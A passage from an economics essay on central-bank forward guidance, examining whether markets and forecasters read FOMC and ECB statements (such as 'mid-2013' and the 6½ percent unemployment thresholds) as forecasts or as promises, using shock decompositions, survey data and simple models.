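| Theory 1: demand shock of 1 | +0.33 | +0.99 |
| Theory 2: supply shock of 1 | +0.14 | −0.94 |
| Theory 2: demand shock of 1 | +0.99 | +0.33 |

Both theories imply the same variances and the same correlation of 0.2 between price and quantity. If the shocks are normally distributed, no amount of data can distinguish the theories.

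Suppose that one day the quantity jumps by 4.7 and the price falls by 0.7. Under Theory 1, a supply shock of 5 with no demand shock explains this. Under Theory 2, it takes a supply shock of about 2.3 and a demand shock of about 4.4 on the same day. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the probability of a combination depends only on the sum of their squares, and 5² is about the same as 2.3² + 4.4², so both explanations are equally likely. With the fat-tailed shocks in Jarociński's example, the single large shock is about five times as likely as the two smaller ones together. A few such days are enough to favour Theory 1 strongly.

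Jarociński applied the same reasoning to the four market prices, estimated four shocks, and only then named them. The table shows the effect of a typical shock (one standard deviation), in basis points.

| Name given to the shock | Federal funds rate after the meeting | Two-year yield | Ten-year yield | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy | 7.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | −26 |
| Odyssean guidance | 0.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 | −43 |
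| Bond purchases | 0.0 | −1.5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| Delphic guidance | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 36 |

The second and fourth shocks both leave the current rate unchanged and raise longer-term rates, but they move share prices in opposite directions. Jarociński did not impose either pattern. The result therefore supports the idea that announcements contain two kinds of news better than sign restrictions can, because researchers who impose opposite signs will find them whether or not the idea is true.

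The method would fail if large shocks always arrived together, because even an extreme day would then show only a mixture of them. Jarociński found that large shocks coincide somewhat more often than they would by chance. The March 2009 announcement, for example, combined guidance with huge bond purchases. But a second model that allowed for such overlap gave almost the same four shocks.

The number of kinds of guidance that researchers find depends partly on which prices they include and how many shocks they look for. Jarociński found a single guidance shock when he applied the same method to interest rates without share prices. When he looked for five shocks instead of four, he found two Delphic ones, one of which moved share prices more than the other.

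### 9 August 2011

The largest Delphic shock that Jarociński found between 2009 and 2019 came on 9 August 2011, when the FOMC announced that it expected very low rates "at least through mid-2013". Jarociński thinks this guidance made investors pessimistic about the economy. It is the best-known possible example of guidance that backfired.

Markets were already in turmoil. Standard & Poor's had cut the US government's credit rating the previous week, and on Monday the Dow Jones index of US shares lost 634 points, or 5.6 percent. Federal Reserve staff charts for the meeting show that Treasury yields and share prices had been falling since the previous meeting.

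The committee published its statement at 2:15 pm on Tuesday. According to The Money Illusion's *Anatomy of a confused market (why real time data is essential)*, the S&P 500 stood at 1135 then and fell 2.7 percent to 1104 by 2:42. CNNMoney's *Treasury yields slide to record low after Fed* (2011) reported that the ten-year Treasury yield, which had closed at 2.33 percent on Monday, briefly touched 2.03 percent, equalling its record low. Yields and shares fell together, as expected if traders had heard bad news about the economy. Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Fed Launches a Wall Street Roller Coaster*, thought the Fed's grim assessment had spooked investors.

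Shares then recovered, and the S&P 500 closed at 1172, 6 percent above its low and 3 percent above its level when the statement came out. It finished the day up 4.74 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Announcement Helps U.S. Stocks Rebound* (2011). The ten-year yield rose back to 2.25 percent, still below Monday's close. By the end of the day, interest rates had fallen and shares had risen, which is the Odyssean pattern.

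Jarociński's half-hour ended at 2:35, seven minutes before shares reached their low. Jarociński and Karadi's method, applied to the same half-hour, would also classify the announcement as bad news about the economy. Lewis (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Announcement-Specific Decompositions of Unconventional Monetary Policy Shocks and Their Effects*, using minute-by-minute prices until just after the market closed. Lewis analysed each announcement separately and identified the shocks from how their volatility rose and faded during the afternoon. For August 2011, Lewis found an Odyssean forward guidance shock, which lowered rate expectations about two years ahead and raised share prices. Eric Swanson's widely used decomposition has only one category for guidance, so it can't distinguish Delphic from Odyssean guidance.

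The case for a longer window is that investors may need more than 20 minutes to work out what an unprecedented statement means. Andy Harless, whom The Money Illusion quotes, argued that traders didn't finish parsing it until the close, and that nothing else could reasonably explain the rally. But a longer window also leaves more time for other influences, and shares often bounce after a day as bad as that Monday. The S&P 500 opened at about 1140 on Wednesday, close to its level just before the statement. Much of the rally had therefore disappeared in less than a day, which is some reason to doubt that it reflected investors' considered judgment.

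Andrade and Ferroni's method would require figures for expected inflation. Uneasy Money's *FOMC Stabilized Inflation Expectations Yesterday and the Stock Market Soared* (2011) makes a claim about those expectations in its headline, but ends by asking readers how much the yields on inflation-protected bonds had moved.

Even the initial fall in shares is hard to attribute to the date. The same Federal Reserve statement reported that household spending had flattened out and the labour market had deteriorated, which could have made traders gloomier even if they inferred nothing from "mid-2013". CNNMoney reported that investors had hoped for hints of further bond purchases and got none. That disappointment could also have pushed shares down, but on its own it should have raised long-term yields, and they fell.

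August 2011 is therefore weaker evidence of backfiring than its place at the top of Jarociński's list suggests. Traders probably did hear bad news at first, but prices can't show how much of it came from the guidance, and the market's overall response reversed within two hours.

### What the labels record

All these researchers classify shocks by their effects on prices. The labels therefore describe how traders responded to an announcement, and are only indirect evidence of what the central bank meant by it.

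Some of the Odyssean shocks came on days when the central bank promised nothing. In Jarociński's results, an Odyssean shock dominates the FOMC announcement of December 1994, more than four years before the committee began to include language about future policy in its statements. Another dominates January 2004, when the committee dropped the words "considerable period", withdrawing a commitment if those words had ever been one. In the euro area, two of the four large Odyssean shocks that Andrade and Ferroni describe came in January 2015, when Draghi announced a big programme of bond purchases, and in October 2015, when he hinted at expanding it. Even the July 2013 guidance was worded as a forecast, with the verb "expects".

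More generally, an Odyssean shock is any news that makes traders expect looser or tighter policy than they thought the economy called for. Andrade and Ferroni give the example of a change in the ECB's preferences about long-run inflation. Under the 2012 definitions, news of that change would be Delphic if the bank made no commitment. An Odyssean shock can also occur when traders correct a mistaken belief about the bank's usual rule, which Bauer and Swanson think happens often.

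The Delphic label can mislead as well. Jarociński's largest Delphic shock came on 3 January 2001, when the FOMC unexpectedly cut its rate between meetings. Traders thought a recession had become less likely, so they expected higher rates later on, and the S&P 500 rose by about 4 percent. They may have reacted this way because they thought the cut itself would help the economy, even though the Delphic label implies that the committee had revealed an optimistic forecast.

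If Delphic shocks reveal what a central bank privately knows, we might expect its staff forecasts to predict them. Andrade and Ferroni found no evidence of this for the ECB, whereas Campbell and colleagues had found a link between the Fed's staff forecasts and changes in expected rates. The ECB test covers only 46 meetings, so it could have missed a modest relationship. Andrade and Ferroni point out that a bank can also reveal its views in other ways, such as by changing its assessment of the risks to the economy. Still, the result leaves some doubt about what traders were learning.

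Jarociński and Karadi (2025) separate some of these cases. They use public news that predicts the surprises to remove the part that reflects traders' mistakes about the Fed's rule. They also compare FOMC announcements with other Fed announcements, where the various shocks differ in size. After these steps, they still find a shock that reveals the central bank's view of the economy. Traders' corrections to their beliefs about the rule matter in daily data but have little effect in monthly data. These results support the claim that traders learn something about the economy from the Fed, but they still don't distinguish a promise from a change in the Fed's preferences.

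*Narratives and the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations* (Benchimol and Mellina, 2026) instead examines how the FOMC's language about inflation, in its statements and the chair's press conferences, relates to breakeven inflation over two to ten years. Breakeven inflation is the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds. Linking particular words to price changes could help separate the two kinds of guidance in a statement like that of August 2011, which contained both a forecast and a date, but this method too would measure how traders responded.

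None of these methods can detect a misread promise by itself, because a Delphic shock appears whether traders mistake a promise for a gloomy forecast or correctly understand a real one. The committee's later account of its August 2011 guidance suggests that it was a forecast, so any traders who became gloomier may have understood it correctly.

The September 2012 statement is a better place to look for a promise that traders misread as a forecast. In it, the committee wrote that policy would stay easy for a considerable time after the recovery strengthened. Of its dated statements, this one came closest to an Odyssean promise. Lewis classifies the market's response as information about the economy, but interest rates and share prices both rose for much of the afternoon, which indicates that the news was good. Lewis found the same pattern in December 2012, when the committee introduced its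 unemployment threshold. If traders had mistaken either statement for a forecast of a longer slump, rates and share prices should both have fallen.

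## When listeners agree on the rate path and disagree on its meaning

A market price combines many traders' views, so it may hardly move when an announcement makes some of them more hopeful and others more worried. Surveys that record each forecaster's answers separately can reveal such a split. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) looks for one in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks US forecasters every quarter about interest rates, inflation and consumption. It concludes that while the FOMC was naming dates, forecasters agreed that rates would stay low but disagreed about why. It also presents a model in which a promise of low rates makes a slump worse if enough people mistake it for a forecast. Most of the figures below come from the 2018 working-paper version.

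### A consensus about rates only

Andrade and colleagues measured disagreement as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecasts. After the policy rate reached the lower bound in December 2008, forecasters soon agreed about the next quarter's rates but not about later ones. In an earlier draft, Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2017) reported that disagreement about rates two years ahead fell by 22 percent under the vague phrases used until mid-2011, and by 67 percent under the dates. Disagreement about rates both one and two years ahead fell to its lowest level since at least 1982.

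After August 2011, forecasters stopped disagreeing about rates but went on disagreeing about the economy much as before. In a still earlier draft, Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2015) found that disagreement about inflation and consumption also fell, but stayed within its usual range.

The 2015 version uses Campbell and colleagues' equation, a policy rule plus deviations, to explain why this combination is odd. If forecasters agree on the rule and on future rates but not on the economy, they must disagree about how far the Fed will depart from the rule.

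The argument fails if the rule prescribes a rate below zero. If it prescribes −3 percent for one forecaster's economy and −1 percent for the other's, both expect a rate of zero without expecting any departure from the rule. Andrade and colleagues point out that disagreement about longer-term rates fell when the FOMC named dates, not when the policy rate first reached the lower bound. This suggests that the dates convinced forecasters the rate would still be near zero in a year or two, but it doesn't suggest that they expected the rule to prescribe a higher rate by then.

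The 2015 version also reports that the usual link between disagreement about inflation and disagreement about rates disappeared once date-based guidance began. But in the simplest regression, the coefficient rose from 0.51 to 0.84. The later period had only 14 quarters, which raised the standard error from 0.14 to 0.75, so these data can't show whether the link disappeared.

### Optimists and pessimists

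In the 2019 article, Andrade and colleagues also followed individual forecasters, comparing each one's survey answers before and after the announcements of August 2011, January 2012 and September 2012. They called forecasters optimists if their revisions to both inflation and consumption growth were above that survey's average, and pessimists if both were below it. They also estimated the policy rule that forecasters seemed to have in mind before the crisis, and used it to calculate how much the rule implied each forecaster should have changed their interest-rate forecast.

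The table shows the average changes in the two-year forecasts, in percentage points.

| Survey and group | Share of forecasters | Consumption growth | Inflation | Interest rate | Rate implied by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011, optimists | 19% | +0.32 | +0.19 | −0.41 | +0.35 |
| November 2011, pessimists | 29% | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| February 2012, optimists | 22% | +0.79 | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.86 |
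| February 2012, pessimists | 23% | +0.13 | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| November 2012, optimists | 36% | +0.20 | +0.19 | −0.04 | +0.23 |
| November 2012, pessimists | 24% | −0.26 | −0.32 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

In November 2011 both groups had lowered their rate forecasts by about 0.4 points. The old rule implied almost exactly this cut for the pessimists, as if they had heard a gloomy forecast from a central bank behaving as usual. Under the same rule, the optimists should have raised their forecasts by 0.35 points, so they expected policy to be about three-quarters of a point looser than the rule implied. Andrade and colleagues call the pessimists' interpretation Delphic and the optimists' Odyssean.

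They found a similar contrast in how forecasters connected inflation with interest rates. From early 2009 until the third quarter of 2011, optimists who raised their inflation forecasts also tended to raise their rate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.41. From the fourth quarter of 2011 to the end of 2012, the correlation was −0.26, so higher expected inflation tended to go with lower expected rates. For pessimists, the correlation was positive in both periods, at 0.15 and then 0.38.

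### How much the sorting explains

The optimists' gap between the expected rate and the rule is partly a product of the definitions. Andrade and colleagues defined optimists as forecasters who had raised their forecasts for inflation and consumption, then applied a rule that prescribes higher rates when inflation and growth are higher, so the rule was bound to give higher rates for optimists than for pessimists. The real finding is that the optimists did not raise their interest-rate forecasts.

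The shares are a poor measure of how many forecasters heard a promise. If revisions to inflation and consumption were unrelated and evenly spread around the average, about a quarter of forecasters would be optimists, a quarter pessimists and half neither. The actual shares are not far from this, with 52, 55 and 40 percent in neither group. Andrade and colleagues think the rise in optimists from 19 to 36 percent shows that some announcements were more convincing than others, and that the wording of September 2012 probably helped. But the survey usually has only about 40 respondents, so the rise is perhaps half a dozen people.

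Because the definitions are relative to the average, forecasters classed as pessimists may not expect weaker growth than they did before. In February 2012 the pessimists had, on average, raised their forecasts of consumption growth. A change in the year they were forecasting may explain this. In the online appendix, Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2018) define the two-year forecasts as averages for the next calendar year, which was 2012 in the November 2011 survey and 2013 in the February survey. Unless they adjusted for this, part of the measured revision is the difference between expected growth in 2012 and in 2013.

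Under the same definition, the forecasts covered only 2012 and 2013. An Odyssean promise would matter most after the economy had recovered, which in November 2012 meant 2014 or 2015. The survey therefore provides little direct evidence on whether anyone expected the Fed to hold rates down in a healthy economy.

The November 2012 results may also reflect the lower bound. Forecasters already expected rates near zero by then, so pessimists could not lower their rate forecasts much further. Optimists may have thought the rule still prescribed a rate below zero. Under the method, pessimists would then seem to expect tighter policy than usual and optimists looser policy, even if neither group expected the Fed to change its behaviour.

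The February 2012 results have a different weakness. The optimists had cut their rate forecasts by 0.37 points and the pessimists by only 0.04. Andrade and colleagues describe these revisions as similar because the difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few forecasters the test could easily miss a real difference.

The first announcement provides the best evidence. The optimists cut their rate forecasts by an average of 0.41 points between August and November 2011, so they must previously have expected rates well above zero. The lower bound therefore does not explain why they expected lower rates in a stronger economy. At least a few forecasters seem to have concluded that policy would be looser than they had thought. They may have heard a promise, decided that the Fed cared more about unemployment than they had realised, or corrected a mistaken belief about its rule, as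 Bauer and Swanson would suggest. Other news in the three months between the surveys may also have affected their forecasts.

The change in the correlation is harder to dismiss. Andrade and colleagues report in their 2017 draft that it is significant at the 1 percent level, although the later estimate of −0.26 has a standard error of about 0.20, so the true correlation might be zero. The survey makes it plausible that forecasters interpreted the same date differently, but it does not show how many held each interpretation.

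### Households

Andrade and colleagues looked for the same split in the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which interviews about 500 US households a month. While the FOMC was naming dates, a record share of households, more than half, expected interest rates to stay the same over the next year. Among households that expected stable or lower rates, the economists compared those that expected better business conditions and above-average inflation with those that expected worse conditions and below-average inflation.

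| Month | Optimistic households | Pessimistic households | Optimists on buying durables | Pessimists on buying durables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| February 2012 | 13% | 28% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| October 2012 | 15% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The last two columns show average answers when people were asked whether it was a good time to buy durable goods such as cars and refrigerators, with higher figures meaning a better time. Optimists were more willing to buy, as they should be if they expected a boom.

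Households that expect good times would be more willing to buy a car whatever the Fed had said. When Andrade and colleagues dropped inflation from their definition of optimists, the share of optimists jumped from 14 percent in September 2011 to 60 percent in February 2012. A new date seems unlikely to explain so large a change. These optimists also expected inflation to be 1 to 2 percentage points lower than the pessimists did. The economist Iván Werning had shown that a promise of low rates can work through an expected boom without raising expected inflation. But a simpler explanation is that cheerful people expect good things in general, including low inflation.

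The survey interviews some households again after six months. Among these, optimists' views on buying durables had improved more than pessimists', but by only 0.07 and 0.08 after the last two announcements. The household results fit the idea that people interpreted the guidance differently, but they would probably look much the same if most households had never heard of it.

### How disbelief turns a promise into bad news

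The article's model shows what would follow if listeners were divided in this way. A shock makes households want to save more, causing a slump that lasts T quarters. The central bank knows T but the public doesn't. Everyone learns the lift-off date, L, and is sure that the bank will stick to it.

Under a Delphic policy, the bank raises its rate as soon as the slump ends, so L = T. Under an Odyssean policy it adds some extra quarters of low rates, k, so L = T + k. (In the full model, k can depend on the length of the slump.) A share α of the public thinks that the bank is unable to commit itself. These disbelievers accept the date, but they don't think the bank would keep its rate at zero in a healthy economy. They conclude that the slump itself must last until lift-off:

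slump expected by disbelievers = L = T + k

The believers subtract the extra quarters and correctly arrive at T. The disbelievers' error is therefore exactly k, and each quarter the bank adds to its promise lengthens the slump they expect by a quarter. Andrade and colleagues call this excess pessimism. This pessimism depends on the disbelievers trusting the bank's date completely. If they thought the bank would raise its rate earlier than announced, they would have less reason to expect a long slump.

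As in the earlier illustration, nothing that happens before quarter T can settle the argument. Until then, the believers spend more because they expect a boom, and the disbelievers spend less because they expect several more bad quarters. Each group also expects the other to admit its mistake at T.

### When a promise does harm

We can work out roughly how many disbelievers it takes for a promise to backfire by leaving inflation out of the model. A household's spending today then depends on how far it expects interest rates to be from the rates that the economy needs. Let each expected quarter of slump lower today's spending by s percent, because even a rate of zero is too high for a slump. Let each expected quarter of extra low rates raise it by e percent. Compared with normal times, spending today is then:

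- believers: −sT + ek
- disbelievers: −s(T + k)
- average: −sT + k × [(1 − α)e − αs]

The promise raises average spending only if the bracket is positive, which requires

α < e / (e + s)

Andrade and colleagues assume that the economy normally needs a real interest rate of 2 percent a year, or 0.5 percent a quarter. Their larger shock lowers the quarterly rate by 1 percentage point, to −0.5 percent. A rate of zero is then 0.5 percentage points too high during the slump and 0.5 too low after it. In their model a household adjusts its spending by half of any gap, so s and e are both 0.25 and the threshold is 50 percent.

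For a slump of 12 quarters, average spending today would be as follows, in percent relative to normal:

| Share of disbelievers | No promise | Promise of 4 extra quarters | Promise of 8 extra quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 25% | −3.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 75% | −3.0 | −3.5 | −4.0 |

If a quarter of the public are disbelievers, the promise loses half its effect. If three-quarters are, it deepens the slump, and a longer promise deepens it further. The "no promise" column assumes that the bank announces lift-off after 12 quarters and that everyone understands this as a plain forecast. Andrade and colleagues don't consider whether the bank would do better to say nothing.

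The threshold is higher when the shock is smaller. With the article's smaller shock of 0.7 points, the economy needs a rate of −0.2 percent a quarter during the slump. A rate of zero is then only slightly too high, so s falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 71 percent. A promise is therefore more likely to backfire in a severe slump, when the bank most wants to make one.

Andrade and colleagues give their own thresholds only in a chart, for a slump of 20 quarters. Their calculation includes inflation and the harm from the later boom. Because of that harm, a bank would give up on promising at a somewhat lower share than the one at which spending starts to fall. They also find a lower threshold for the larger shock.

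When fewer people disbelieve the promise, the central bank may do best to promise a longer period of low rates. In one example with a 12-quarter slump, the bank should promise five extra quarters of low rates if everyone believes it, but six if 25% of the public don't. As the share of disbelievers rises further, the best promise gets shorter, until the bank should promise nothing.

In the earlier example of a promised boom, each point of expected boom raised output in the slump by one point. If it instead raises output by m points, the promise that minimises the bank's loss is a boom of 4m/(1 + m²) percent. Disbelievers reduce m. When m falls from 2 to 1, the best boom grows from 1.6 to 2 percent, because the bank needs a bigger promise to get the same effect. When m falls to 0.5, the best boom shrinks back to 1.6 percent, because each point of boom now raises output in the slump too little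 to justify a larger one. When m is zero, the bank should promise no boom.

Andrade and colleagues proved this rise and fall only for the special case where two features of households' preferences are equal. In some of their other simulations, the best promise gets shorter as soon as there are any disbelievers. The excess pessimism remains even then, so the warning about harm seems to apply more generally than the advice to promise more.

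The survey can't show whether the promise, if there was one, helped or harmed. Pessimists made up 60 percent of the two groups combined in November 2011, 51 percent in February 2012 and 40 percent in November 2012. That seems to put the United States close to the threshold for a large shock, but sorting forecasters at random around the average would also give about 50 percent. In the 2015 version, Andrade and colleagues suggested that a share of disbelievers close to the threshold could explain why guidance had much less effect on the economy than standard models predict. That is possible, but those models may simply overstate how much people respond to distant interest rates.

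### Doubting that a promise will be kept

Bodenstein, Hebden and Nunes (2012) also studied a central bank that people only partly believe, and reached a more encouraging conclusion. In their working paper, *Imperfect Credibility and the Zero Lower Bound on the Nominal Interest Rate*, the bank announces a plan and keeps to it each quarter with a fixed probability that everyone knows. Otherwise it drops the plan and chooses a new one. If the probability is 75 percent, the bank has a 32 percent chance of keeping a promise about the rate four quarters ahead.

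Bodenstein and colleagues found that a central bank with weak credibility should promise low rates for even longer than a fully credible one would, because people discount what it says. Andrade and colleagues summarise this as showing that a longer promise can always compensate for weak credibility. That slightly overstates the result, because Bodenstein and colleagues still find a deeper recession when credibility is low. But weak credibility only makes a longer promise less effective in their model, whereas too many disbelievers make it harmful in Andrade and colleagues' model.

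The results differ because of what people can learn about the slump from the bank's announcement. In the model of Bodenstein and colleagues, everyone can already see the shock, so a later lift-off date contains no bad news. Suppose people know that the slump will last 12 quarters and see a 25 percent chance that the bank will keep a promise of 8 extra quarters. On average they expect two extra quarters, and with the numbers used above, spending is 2.5 percent below normal instead of 3. If people instead have to infer the length of the slump from the date, and only 25 percent of them recognise the promise, spending is 4 percent below normal.

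The harm depends on what people doubt about the bank's promise, not on whether they disagree with one another. Andrade and colleagues note that α could equally be the probability that each person gives to a Delphic policy, which brings the model close to the earlier illustration with a single listener. Someone who doubts that the bank will keep its promise expects fewer quarters of low rates, while someone who doubts that it has made one expects more quarters of slump.

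Interest-rate expectations can help tell these doubts apart. People who expect the bank to break its promise should expect higher rates than it has announced, as traders did in Sweden in 2009, while people who take the promise for a forecast should expect the announced rates. US forecasters' two-year rate forecasts fell close to zero after the FOMC named its dates, which suggests that few of them expected it to raise rates early. The conditions for excess pessimism therefore seem to have existed in the United States, provided that forecasters also relied on the FOMC to judge how long the slump would last. Bauer and Swanson's survey gives some reason to doubt that they did.

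The model also assumes that the bank made a promise. Bodenstein and colleagues concluded that the Fed's credibility was low after the crisis. In their working paper, they based this partly on public statements by Fed officials that they were not considering a promise to push inflation and output above target. Those statements are at least as consistent with the Fed making no promise. If it made none, k was zero, the pessimists of November 2011 had understood the date correctly, and their gloom was not excess pessimism. Charles Plosser, who had voted against the "mid-2013" date, said in March 2014 that the FOMC "has not been clear about the purpose of its forward guidance".

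## Does clearer wording make a promise sound like one?

A central bank can try to make a promise easier to recognise by wording it more clearly. Between 2009 and 2012 the FOMC moved from an open-ended phrase to a date, then added that easy policy would continue into the recovery, and finally named economic thresholds. Such wording can help people recognise a promise only if a bank that was merely forecasting would have worded its statement differently.

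### Four ways to say that rates will stay low

The wordings in the last two columns of the table are invented.

| Form | FOMC example | A forecaster could write | Only a promiser would write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "An extended period" (2009) | "The slump will be long, so rates will stay low for an extended period." | "We will keep rates low for an extended period, however soon the slump ends." |
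| Dated | "At least through mid-2013" (2011) | "We expect the economy to need near-zero rates until mid-2013." | "We will not raise rates before mid-2013, even if the economy recovers first." |
| Thresholds | Near-zero rates at least while unemployment is above 6½ percent (2012) | "We would not normally raise rates with unemployment above 6½ percent." | "We will wait for 6½ percent, although we would normally raise rates sooner." |
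| Longer than conditions would warrant | Easy policy for "a considerable time after the economic recovery strengthens" (2012) | "The economy will still be weak when the recovery strengthens." | "We will keep rates at zero after our usual rule calls for a rise." |

An open-ended phrase doesn't specify how long rates will stay low or why. Nobody can tell when the bank has broken it, so it would be a weak promise even if people recognised it as one. A date specifies how long but not why, and people can also read it as a sign of how long the bank expects the slump to last.

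Unlike a date, a threshold gives people little reason to infer a longer slump. If they hear that rates will stay low until unemployment falls to 6½ percent, they must use their own forecast to work out when that will be. They may still mistake the promise for a description of the bank's ordinary rule. On the day the FOMC adopted its thresholds, Michael Gapen of Barclays wrote that they "could very well overcome some of the previous confusion" about dates (New York Times, *Fed ties rates to joblessness*, 2012).

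The fourth form comes closest to what Krugman, Eggertsson and Woodford recommended. In September 2012 Bernanke said easy policy would remain "even as the economy picks up", according to the Federal Reserve's *Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2012). But an economy can pick up and still be so weak that a bank following its usual rule would hold its rate at zero. If inflation is 1 percent and the output gap narrows from −6 to −4 percent, the rate prescribed by the balanced-approach rule rises only from −3.5 to −1.5 percent. To keep its statement from being read as a forecast, the bank would have to compare its plans with its usual conduct rather than with the state of the economy.

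Even that comparison would show only a departure, which a bank could announce simply because its goals had changed. To make the commitment clear as well, the bank would have to say that it expected to be tempted to raise rates early and would resist. The FOMC's statements from 2008 to 2012 did not say this.

### The Evans rule

Economists call the thresholds of December 2012 the Evans rule, after their main advocate, but Evans's own proposal was a different one, the 7/3 rule. Campbell and colleagues explained in 2012 that the 7/3 rule was meant to keep rates low as the economy began to expand, with a safeguard in case inflation threatened to rise too far.

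| | Evans's 7/3 proposal | The FOMC's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 7 percent | 6½ percent |
| Inflation | 3 percent, expected over the medium term | 2½ percent, projected one to two years ahead |
| Longer-term inflation expectations | No separate condition | Must remain well anchored |
| When the economy crosses a line | The Fed starts raising its rate | The committee considers whether to raise its rate |

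The committee was more patient about unemployment than Evans had proposed and less tolerant of inflation. It specified only when it would not raise rates, so Bernanke called the conditions "thresholds, not triggers", according to the Federal Reserve's March 2013 transcript.

Some arithmetic supports reading this as an Odyssean promise. Suppose unemployment has fallen to 6½ percent and inflation is 1½ percent. On the same assumptions as the earlier check on "late 2014", the output gap is −1.8 percent. Taylor's formula then gives a policy rate of about 2.4 percent, and the balanced-approach rule gives about 1.5 percent. With inflation at the 2½ percent limit, the two rules give roughly 4 and 3 percent. A committee that still held its rate at zero would be setting it below what either rule prescribes, and the higher inflation was, the more tempted it would be to raise the rate.

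In December 2013 Bernanke went further, saying that near-zero rates would probably remain appropriate "well past the time" that unemployment fell below 6½ percent, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript. But he added that this was especially true if projected inflation stayed below 2 percent, which would be an ordinary reason to keep rates low.

There is also a good case that the thresholds were Delphic. The Federal Reserve (2012) described them as consistent with its earlier dates. In September most policymakers had expected unemployment of 6.0 to 6.8 percent at the end of 2015, soon after their "mid-2015" date, so a threshold of 6½ percent was close to their existing forecast. The committee seems to have translated the date into an unemployment rate. Evans himself later cited the thresholds as an example of a policy "not very far from our familiar operating framework".

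The arithmetic also depends on the neutral interest rate, which both formulas put at 2 percent after inflation. If the crisis had temporarily lowered it to ½ percent, the balanced-approach rule would give a policy rate of about zero with unemployment at 6½ percent and inflation at 1½ percent. The same threshold would then describe the committee's usual policy. People could not tell from the statement whether it did, because the committee did not say what its usual rule would call for when unemployment reached 6½ percent.

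The thresholds were probably at most a mild promise. Outsiders could check the committee's conduct against them more easily than against an open-ended phrase, but could not tell from them whether that conduct was unusual. When the committee dropped the thresholds in March 2014, unemployment was still slightly above 6½ percent. The committee had kept its rate near zero throughout, as it said it would, but a bank following the balanced-approach rule with a low neutral rate would have done the same.

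The market's response that day is weak evidence of whether the statement sounded like a promise. Share prices jumped after the statement and then fell during the press conference, when Bernanke insisted that the Fed was not significantly increasing its efforts. The S&P 500 ended the day up 0.04 percent. The committee also announced further bond purchases that day, as Treasury & Risk's *Fed to expand asset purchases next year* (2012) reported, so the initial jump may have had little to do with the thresholds.

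### The change of language in August 2003

An earlier change of wording is easier to study because the FOMC was not buying bonds on a large scale and its policy rate was still above the lower bound. Lunsford (2020), in *Policy Language and Information Effects in the Early Days of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, studied February 2000 to May 2006 and split the period at August 2003, when the committee began to talk directly about future rates. Acosta used the same dividing line.

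The figures here come from Lunsford's 2019 manuscript, which covers 28 scheduled meetings in the first period and 23 in the second. For each meeting, Lunsford averaged the half-hour changes in the rates traders expected after each of the next three meetings, a span of up to about six months, then removed the part that the surprise in the current rate could predict. The result is a kind of path factor.

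The table shows the changes that accompanied a 10-basis-point fall in this measure. The market figures cover the whole day of the meeting, and the forecasts are Blue Chip averages for the next three quarters.

| | February 2000 to June 2003 | August 2003 to May 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0 percent | +2.3 percent |
| Expected share-price volatility (VIX index) | +0.2 points | −2.1 points |
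| Extra yield on riskier three-year company bonds | −0.5 basis points | −6.4 basis points |
| Growth forecast | −0.14 percentage points | +0.08 percentage points |
| Unemployment forecast | +0.05 percentage points | −0.03 percentage points |

When the expected path for rates fell, shares tended to fall in the first period and rise in the second. When Lunsford pooled the periods, these responses largely cancelled out, leaving an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates for forecasts are much less precise than those for markets. Only the difference in growth forecasts is statistically significant, and the second-period estimates could all be zero.

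The second-period result for shares holds up when Lunsford drops any single meeting. The first-period result depends heavily on March 2001, which had the largest surprise. Without it, the fall in shares shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6 percent, with a standard error of 0.6, though the difference between the periods remains significant at the 1 percent level. Bauer and Swanson also singled out that month as one when public news had given forecasters reason to be gloomy. So the evidence that investors treated rate guidance as policy after 2003 is stronger than the evidence that they treated earlier statements as bad news.

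Traders also seem to have found the new language reliable. The average surprise in the current rate, ignoring its direction, fell from 4.6 basis points in the first period to 0.6 in the second. Lunsford still found a clear break in August 2003 after controlling for the size of recent rate changes and the state of the economy.

The committee's records contain evidence on both sides of the old dispute over whether "considerable period" was a promise. According to the August 2003 minutes, the committee would want to keep policy easy for longer than in past recoveries, a departure from its usual conduct. But the minutes also record that it "could not commit itself to a particular policy course". At the next meeting Donald Kohn, a committee member, called the phrase "more of a semi-commitment". Outsiders didn't have these records when the statement came out, though Lunsford notes that speeches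 that summer had prepared them for the idea.

For this reason Lunsford prefers the term "policy-inclination" guidance to Odyssean guidance. Only the first four of the 23 meetings used "considerable period". Most of the others came while the committee was raising rates at a "measured" pace, so investors were mainly learning how fast policy would tighten. The results show that investors can treat talk about rates as news about policy, but not that they can recognise a promise to keep rates low in a healthy economy.

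The economy also changed between the two periods. The first included the 2001 recession, and the second was a recovery, when investors may have worried less about what the Fed knew and more about how quickly it would tighten. Lunsford excluded emergency rate cuts between meetings to reduce this problem, and adding two of them back made little difference. But with only one change of language to study, its effect can't be completely separated from that of the recovery.

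### The end of "never pre-commit"

The ECB's presidents used to tell reporters that the bank never pre-committed to future interest rates. They were denying that their guidance was Odyssean, so traders had good reason to take it as a forecast. The ECB mostly stopped saying this around July 2013, when it began giving explicit guidance on rates.

Andrade and Ferroni split their sample at July 2012, when the interest rate on banks' deposits at the ECB reached zero. They estimated how markets responded when the path factor lowered the one-year interest rate by 10 basis points.

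| | Before July 2012 | From July 2012 to January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year expected inflation | −3 basis points | +7 basis points |
| Share prices | −0.1 percent (not distinguishable from zero) | +1.1 percent |

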